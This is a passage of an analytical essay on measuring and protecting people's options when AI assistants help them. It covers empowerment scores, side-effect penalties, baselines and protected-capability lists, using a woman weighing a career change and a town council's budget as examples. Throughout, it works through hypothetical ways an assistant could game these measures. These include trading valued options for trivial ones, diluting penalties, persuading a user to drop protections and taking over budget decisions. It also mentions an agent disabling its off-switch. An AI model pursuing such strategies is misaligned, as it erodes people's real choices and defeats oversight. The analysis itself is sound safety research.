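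A compromise between two options can add nothing to the effective number of options. Leinster and Meckes point out that the mix of species that maximises diversity sometimes leaves a species out completely. Suppose a woman can keep her job, study full time, or take a part-time course alongside her job. The first two options have nothing in common, and the part-time course is 0.5 similar to each. The effective number is 2 with or without the part-time course, so an AI assistant could close off that option without lowering its score, even though it may be the only one of the three she both wants and can afford. Van Hees has a related objection to measures that depend only on the extremes of a menu. Such measures imply that people who may voice only far-left or far-right opinions have as much freedom of speech as people who may also voice everything in between.

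### Who decides what is similar

*Entropy and Diversity* (2020), a book by Leinster, describes the measures as "almost completely neutral" about what similarity means. Biologists can judge similarity by genes, ancestry or traits, and each choice gives a different kind of diversity. Bossert and colleagues think that in social questions similarity is a matter of "objective judgment or social norms". That seems workable for political parties, which can be compared by their positions on tax or defence, but there is no agreed list of features for comparing the ways a person's life might go.

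The scale matters as well as the list. *Representational Rényi heterogeneity* (2019) gives the usual formula for turning a distance $D$ into a similarity, $e^{-uD}$, where the user chooses the scaling factor $u$. Suppose the colours are 0.05 apart and all other pairs of options are so far apart that their similarity is negligible. With $u=1$, the colours have a similarity of 0.95 and the swap lowers the woman's score. With $u=30$, their similarity is 0.22 and the swap raises her score slightly, from 3.00 to 3.02 bits.

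A designer could let the AI judge which options differ. One way is to measure the difference between two outcomes by the distance between a neural network's representations of them. Alternatively, the network could merge situations it treats as equivalent, and the assistant could compute empowerment over the merged states. Heitzig and Potham lean toward letting the AI judge, since they hope to derive the goal set from what language models have learned, but they leave estimating and testing their measures to a companion paper.

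Which options a network represents as similar depends on its training. A network trained on text might place the two nursing courses close together because their descriptions share nearly every word. One trained to predict later events, like those of Myers and colleagues, is more likely to keep them apart, since only one course leads to a job on a hospital ward. It may also merge the wall colours, because life goes on in much the same way after any of them. This repeats the defence from long-run options, and it too can miss differences that people value for their own sake. An evening with an old friend and an evening alone may lead to the same later events, so the network may merge them.

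The similarities can also change as the network learns. An assistant that spent months helping people decorate would get better at telling magnolia from ivory, because the difference helps it predict what they ask for next. If the similarity between colours in its representation fell from 0.95 to 0.20, the woman's score after the swap would rise from 2.60 to 3.06 bits without any change in her life. If developers trained the representation and the assistant together to raise the score, training would favour a representation that treats the options the assistant can easily supply as different from one another.

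Freezing the representation before the assistant starts work would prevent this. But a fixed network will mistakenly place some trivially different outcomes too far apart, and an assistant that searches for high scores will tend to find these errors. The frozen network would also have to compare options that did not exist when its training ended.

People could supply the similarities themselves by saying how much they would mind getting one outcome in place of another. The woman would mind getting the course that doesn't lead to registration in place of the one that does. She would hardly mind getting a new font in place of a new ringtone, so those two would count as roughly one option, however different they look. This method deals with both kinds of error, but it depends on what she wants, so her answers would change if the assistant persuaded her that any course would do.

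## Forbidding gains in one option to pay for losses in another

Weights and similarities change how much each option adds to the score, but the score is still a single total, so a large enough gain in one option can make up for a loss in another. A designer can block this by comparing options one at a time and counting only the losses.

### Counting only the losses

Researchers at DeepMind worked out a penalty of this kind for robots that cause needless damage, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, considered penalising lost empowerment instead and saw what was wrong with it. If an agent replaced the sushi on a restaurant's conveyor belt with a vase, empowerment could stay the same, because one reachable state would have taken the place of another. Their *relative reachability*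 penalty looks at each state separately:

$$d(s;s')=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal S}\max\bigl(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\bigr)$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $s'$ is the baseline, and $R(s;x)$ ranges from 0 if $x$ cannot be reached from $s$ to 1 if reaching it is certain. In a discounted version, $R$ is also lower when reaching $x$ takes longer. States that have become easier to reach contribute zero. The agent receives its task reward minus $\kappa d$, where $\kappa$ sets how strict the penalty is.

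Krakovna and colleagues apply the formula to what the AI can reach, but it works as well for what a person can reach. The woman in the earlier example has sixteen possible end states, and the assistant takes away three that she could reach with certainty. The penalty is 3/16, or about 0.19, and adding wall colours does not lower it.

*Attainable utility preservation* is a close relative. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the states with a set of auxiliary reward functions. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most reward of kind $i$ that the agent could go on to collect after taking action $a$, and $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing. The agent's reward for its task falls by $\lambda$ times

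$$\frac{\sum_i \bigl|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\bigr|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

The vertical bars mean that gains count against the agent as much as losses do. With one auxiliary reward for each of the woman's end states, the two penalties compare as follows:

| What the assistant does | Change in empowerment | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds eight wall colours | +1.00 bits | 0 | 1.00 |
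| Removes three valued options | −0.68 bits | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Does both | +0.70 bits | 0.19 | 1.38 |

The swap incurs both penalties, but the second penalises offering paint more than taking away the woman's career. Turner and colleagues penalised gains because an AI that is about to be shut down can achieve more of almost everything by disabling its off-switch, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. In their five small test worlds, the version that counted only losses failed only the off-switch test. That concern is about the AI's own power. When the options belong to a person, counting only losses seems better, because otherwise the assistant would be penalised for helping her.

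### Long lists and vague goals

In relative reachability, the average loss from removing the same options shrinks as the list of states grows. If the list held a thousand trivial states alongside the woman's original eight, the average loss from removing the three valued options would be 3/1,008, or about 0.003. Suppose the assistant's task is to raise her empowerment. On the list of sixteen, the swap gains 0.70 bits, so any $\kappa$ above about 3.7 deters it. On the longer list, exchanging the three valued options for all thousand trivial ones gains 6.97 bits, and $\kappa$ would have to be above 2,300 to deter the exchange.

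Dividing losses by what she had at the baseline, as Turner and colleagues do, doesn't stop the assistant from shrinking the penalty by adding trivial options first. If she loses three of eight options, the penalty is 3/8, even if a thousand trivial states become reachable at the same time. But the assistant could add the thousand first and remove the three a month later. If only losses count, the first step then has no penalty, and the second has a penalty of about 0.003 because she now has 1,008 options.

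Adding up the losses avoids both problems, since three lost options always count as 3. But it brings back the question of what counts as one option. Closing a paint shop that stocks 720 shades would count as a loss 240 times as large as taking away nursing, her job and the move to her mother's town combined. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state a weight, perhaps learned from human feedback, but this requires the same information as weighting goals.

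The auxiliary rewards can also let one option substitute for another. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, and in one test world five random reward functions were enough to stop the agent from pushing a crate into a corner. They take this as evidence that different goals depend on much the same conditions, and that protecting arbitrary goals therefore also protects the right one. That is plausible for a crate that blocks a corridor, but it works badly for the woman, because a random reward function gives some value to every end state and will usually value another option nearly as much as the one she lost.

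Suppose each reward function assigns each of the sixteen end states a random value between 0 and 1. The best of her original eight options is worth 0.889 on average. The swap lowers the best attainable value under only 3/16 of the reward functions, and the average loss across all reward functions is 0.013. To stop one option from substituting for another, a designer needs a separate reward function for each option, which means listing the states again.

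Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, meet the same difficulty from another direction. Their agent protects other people's prospects, not its own. It has a set of value functions $V$, each describing how well things might go for others from a given state, and in one version it earns

$$\sum_V P(V)\,\min\bigl(V(s),V(s_0)\bigr)$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state and $P(V)$ is the probability of each value function. The minimum caps each value at its starting level, so improvements beyond that earn nothing. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues nevertheless admit that the best policy might cause harm and do just enough good to balance it. This can happen when one value function covers many things. If $V$ gives the woman 10 points for a career and 1 for each room she redecorates, ten redecorated rooms make up for the career. The cap doesn't prevent this, because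 the total only returns to its starting level.

They also consider rewarding the agent for the worst case, the lowest value under any $V$ that might be correct. With one value function per end state, the worst case for the woman is already zero, because eight of the sixteen end states were out of reach from the start. The assistant could then take away the eight she does have without lowering its reward. If the designer restricts the list to her original eight options, losing the first lowers the worst case from 1 to 0, and losing the other seven doesn't lower it further.

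### Losses compared with what

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) discusses how hard it is in practice to choose the baseline, the measure of deviation and the strength of the penalty. The obvious baseline is the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues test this with a belt that carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, nobody can get back to the starting state, so the agent has an incentive to take the dish off the belt. An assistant with this baseline would also have an incentive to stop the woman from enrolling on the nursing course, because enrolling ends her present job.

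Changing the baseline to what would have happened if the agent had never acted removes that incentive but creates another. In a second test, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. It then puts the vase back, because the vase is broken in the baseline. Similarly, an assistant might earn a reward for saving the woman's job. In the baseline, she loses the job and has time for a full-time course, an option she now lacks. After collecting its reward, the assistant could reduce the penalty by letting her lose the job.

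The *stepwise* baseline in the paper's title compares each action with doing nothing at that step. To catch delayed effects, it compares how both situations would develop if the agent then did nothing. The penalty applies to each change only once, when the agent makes it, so the agent has no reason to undo a good deed. With this baseline, agents using either relative reachability or attainable utility avoided the bad behaviour in every gridworld where Krakovna and colleagues tested it.

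They also describe a case where this baseline fails. If an AI is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash, so the AI gets no extra penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Similarly, if the woman's assistant is handling her application to the nursing course, doing nothing means missing the deadline, so the stepwise penalty for missing it is zero. The more she relies on the assistant, the fewer of her options this baseline protects.

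A different reference point might help. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a 2021 proposal by Kosoy to compare an agent that can hand any decision to a human with one that always does. Under that baseline, the woman would have known that she had to send the application herself and probably would have, so the missed deadline would count as a loss. The designer would then have to predict how well she would manage on her own, which gets harder the longer she has had help.

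### Losses that leave every state reachable

Reachability is calculated for the best possible course of action, so it misses the same losses as channel capacity. When the assistant adds eleven colours to the woman's list of eight, her chance of picking the option she wants falls from 74% to 53% (with $\beta=3$), but the penalty is zero because she could still pick it. The penalty is also zero when the assistant moves the nursing course to the last page of results and her chance of noticing it falls from 90% to 10%.

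Yang and colleagues, who built the Disempower-Grid worlds, identify a third case, in which a person's actions no longer make a difference but a state stays reachable because other people or machines can still bring it about. Suppose the woman used to decide whether to apply for the course, and the assistant now decides for her, enrolling her half the time whatever she does. Both outcomes are still possible, so a measure of which states are reachable shows no change. But the mutual information between her action and the outcome has fallen from as much as one bit to zero.

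The penalty can cover all three losses if it uses the woman's access to each option instead of $R$, and if that access takes into account the assistant's policy and her own mistakes and habits of attention. In the third case, her access to enrolment falls from 100% to 50%. When the assistant adds the eleven colours, her access to each of her original options falls by 21 percentage points, giving a penalty of 0.09 averaged over the nineteen options. Removing the three valued options from the original list without adding colours would give a penalty of 0.12 on the same scale.

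This version also penalises good additions. With $\beta=3$, telling her about a ninth option lowers her access to each of the other eight by nearly three percentage points, even if the ninth is the best. An assistant that could never reduce access to any option would be unable to mention a new one. It would need some allowance for small losses, or a shorter list of options to protect.

### A last bit of anything

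Heitzig and Potham also wanted to keep some losses from being traded away, but between people. Their score for the power of a whole group combines the individual scores $I_h$ as

$$P=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

where the *inequality aversion* parameter $\xi$ (xi) is positive. Suppose one person's power falls from one bit to zero. Her term in the sum rises from $2^{-\xi}$ to 1. If $k$ other people also start with one bit each, the most that unlimited power for all of them can do is remove their terms, which takes $k2^{-\xi}$ off the sum. So when $k\le 2^{\xi}-1$, nothing given to the others makes up for her loss. Heitzig and Potham describe this as protecting a person's last bit of choice.

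The strength of the protection depends on $\xi$. In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham suggest a value of at least 1 and use 1 as their example. A value of 1 protects her only against a gain by one other person. Protecting her against gains by a million people would require a $\xi$ of about 20.

$\xi$ affects trades between people but not trades between one person's own options, whatever its value. For a group of one, the formula reduces to $\xi$ times her individual score. If the woman's last bit of power is the choice between keeping her job and retraining, the assistant can replace it with a choice between magnolia and ivory, and her power stays at one bit.

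Heitzig and Potham say that *minimal individual rights* could motivate such strong protection for the least powerful. But a trivial choice can also satisfy a minimal right. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), Sen required only that a person have the final say over at least one pair of social alternatives, such as whether to have pink walls or white ones. He kept the requirement as weak as possible to show that even this much liberty can conflict with unanimous preferences. The paint chart would meet this requirement for the woman even if she lost the choices she cares about.

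In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham suggest using power as a limit on what the assistant may do while it helps someone with other goals. An action is permissible if

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[-2^{-L(s')}\bigr]\;\ge\;-\frac{2^{-\eta P(s)}}{1-\gamma_r}$$

Here $L$ is long-term power, $\eta$ controls how far the assistant evens out power over time, and $\gamma_r$ is its discount factor. The right-hand side is the value of a future in which the group's power stays permanently at today's level. With $\gamma_r=0.99$, the other parameters at 1 and no mistakes, the limit is −12.5 for the woman's original eight options. Her thirteen options after the swap give −7.7, which is above the limit, so the swap is permissible. The assistant could even remove all eight original options and leave only the eight colours, because that would meet the limit exactly.

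A constraint does have one advantage over a penalty, since no amount of task reward can justify breaching it. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) puts a constraint protecting the recipient of care first, and the agent pursues its own objective only among the acceptable actions. It contrasts this with earlier work that put the task first and reduced side effects only within an allowed loss of performance. A penalty of strength $\kappa$ falls between these approaches, because $\kappa$ sets how much task reward it takes to outweigh a breach. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) shows how to adjust that trade-off while a system runs, with a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, but someone has to recognise those outcomes when they happen.

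### Naming what an assistant may not trade

The remaining approach is to specify which options or abilities must not be traded away. Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the *capability approach*, which judges how well off people are by what they are able to do and be. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, affiliation with other people, play, and control over one's political and material environment. She holds that people are entitled to a threshold level of each, and that more of one cannot make up for a shortage of another.

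London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, build a mathematical model of AI assistance on this approach. They reject the assumption that every aspect of a person's life fits on one scale of value, and treat the basic social minimum as a claim to function above a threshold in distinct spheres of life. They criticise an earlier model of assistance because a machine could satisfy it by helping people with trivial goals that have little to do with their well-being. They hold that real assistance must both meet the social minimum and help people advance their own plans.

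A threshold rule for an assistant could take this form. For every protected item $j$,

$$A_j\;\ge\;\min\bigl(\tau_j,\;A_j^{0}\bigr)$$

where $A_j$ is the person's access to the item if the assistant goes ahead, $A_j^{0}$ is her access at the baseline, and $\tau_j$ is the threshold. If she was already below the threshold, the assistant may not push her lower. The woman might protect her job, the move and the nursing course at 60% each. With $\beta=3$, she starts at 74%. The rule forbids the swap, and it forbids hiding the nursing course. It allows the assistant to add six wall colours, which brings her to 61%, but not eleven. Because each item has its own condition, the length of the list doesn't dilute the protection.

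How much the rule protects depends on how specific the items are. If an item is "paid work", the assistant can close off the nursing course as long as she can find an office job. If it is "contact with family", a video call might count as a substitute for moving near her mother. So a general list blocks trades between careers and wall colours but allows trades between one career and another. A specific list blocks both, but somebody has to write a different one for every person.

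London and Heidari say in a footnote that they do not intend their model to be made machine-readable and used to automate compliance, and that they expect serious ethical and technical difficulties if someone tries. Heitzig and Potham raise the related objection that a list of fundamental capabilities is difficult to compile, and that applying it requires an AI with a deep understanding of meaning. They designed their own score to work without that understanding.

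### The budget and the benches

Some protections name a decision and the people who must make it. Suppose a town council, acting as one body, chooses each year among four budgets, which gives it two bits of power. An AI system that runs the town's administration starts choosing the budget itself, and in exchange gives the council twenty yes-or-no votes on park furniture, such as whether to put a bench by the pond. The council can now choose among $2^{20}$ possible outcomes, which gives it 20 bits of power.

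None of the general safeguards prevents this. The permissibility constraint allows it because the council's score has risen tenfold, and with 20 bits the council is far from losing its last one. Relative reachability registers only a tiny loss. If a state records both the budget and the furniture, there are $4\times2^{20}$, or about 4.2 million, states. The council has lost three of them (the other three budgets, with the furniture as it was), so the penalty is 0.0000007.

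A simple rule that only the council may adopt the budget solves this problem. Such rules are common in government. In England, for example, a council must set its council tax at a full meeting and cannot delegate the decision to a committee or an official. To follow such a rule, an AI system would only have to recognise a budget, without calculating how many benches it is worth.

The decision can still become hollow. The AI system might draft all four budgets, and they might differ by only 0.1% of spending. Or the council might meet for three hours and spend eight minutes on each of the twenty furniture votes, leaving twenty minutes for the budget. The councillors would still hold the deciding vote, but they would have little to decide or little time to decide it. A useful rule would therefore also have to require, for example, that councillors can amend the budget or propose their own, see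 the figures a month ahead, and vote on the budget before the furniture.

### Who writes the list, and what it costs

Whoever writes the list decides what an assistant may take away. Nussbaum treats her list as open to revision and lets each society set the thresholds. Sen has declined to endorse any fixed list because he thinks people should decide what belongs on it through public discussion, rather than have a theorist decide through theory alone. An AI assistant could follow a short list set in law, plus entries that each person adds. The woman's neighbour, who cares most about singing in a choir, could then protect that option herself, even though a survey would give it almost no weight.

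An assistant could persuade the woman to remove a personal entry, such as the nursing course, and then close that option. To make this harder, a designer could let additions take effect at once but make removals wait three months and require confirmation from someone other than the assistant. The delay would stop a hasty change, but the assistant could keep persuading her until the three months were over. If removals were impossible, the list would fill up with things she no longer wanted.

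A long list of protected items blocks many useful projects, because useful changes usually close some option. Suppose each project has a 2% chance of breaching each protected item, independently of the others. Then 82% of projects can go ahead with ten items on the list, 36% with fifty, and under 2% with two hundred. Protected items can also conflict. If two people each have a protected 60% chance of a nursing place and only one place is left, no assistant can satisfy both. The list could instead protect the right to apply and be considered fairly, but that is a weaker protection.

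Krakovna and colleagues prefer penalties to constraints for this reason. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, so a rule against irreversible changes would forbid it even when someone wants an omelette. Heitzig and Potham similarly warn that requiring long-term power never to fall might leave the assistant with no permissible action. Requiring that no option ever closes is stricter still, since people lose some options just by getting older.

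Much of this problem disappears if people can close their own protected options. When the woman accepts her nursing place, an assistant could send her resignation letter, because the rule restricts only what the assistant does on its own initiative. A council could also vote to merge with its neighbour and permanently give up its separate budget. The exemption has to cover such decisions, or the assistant would be protecting the councillors' options against their own wishes. With this exemption, it matters a great deal who briefed the councillors before the vote.
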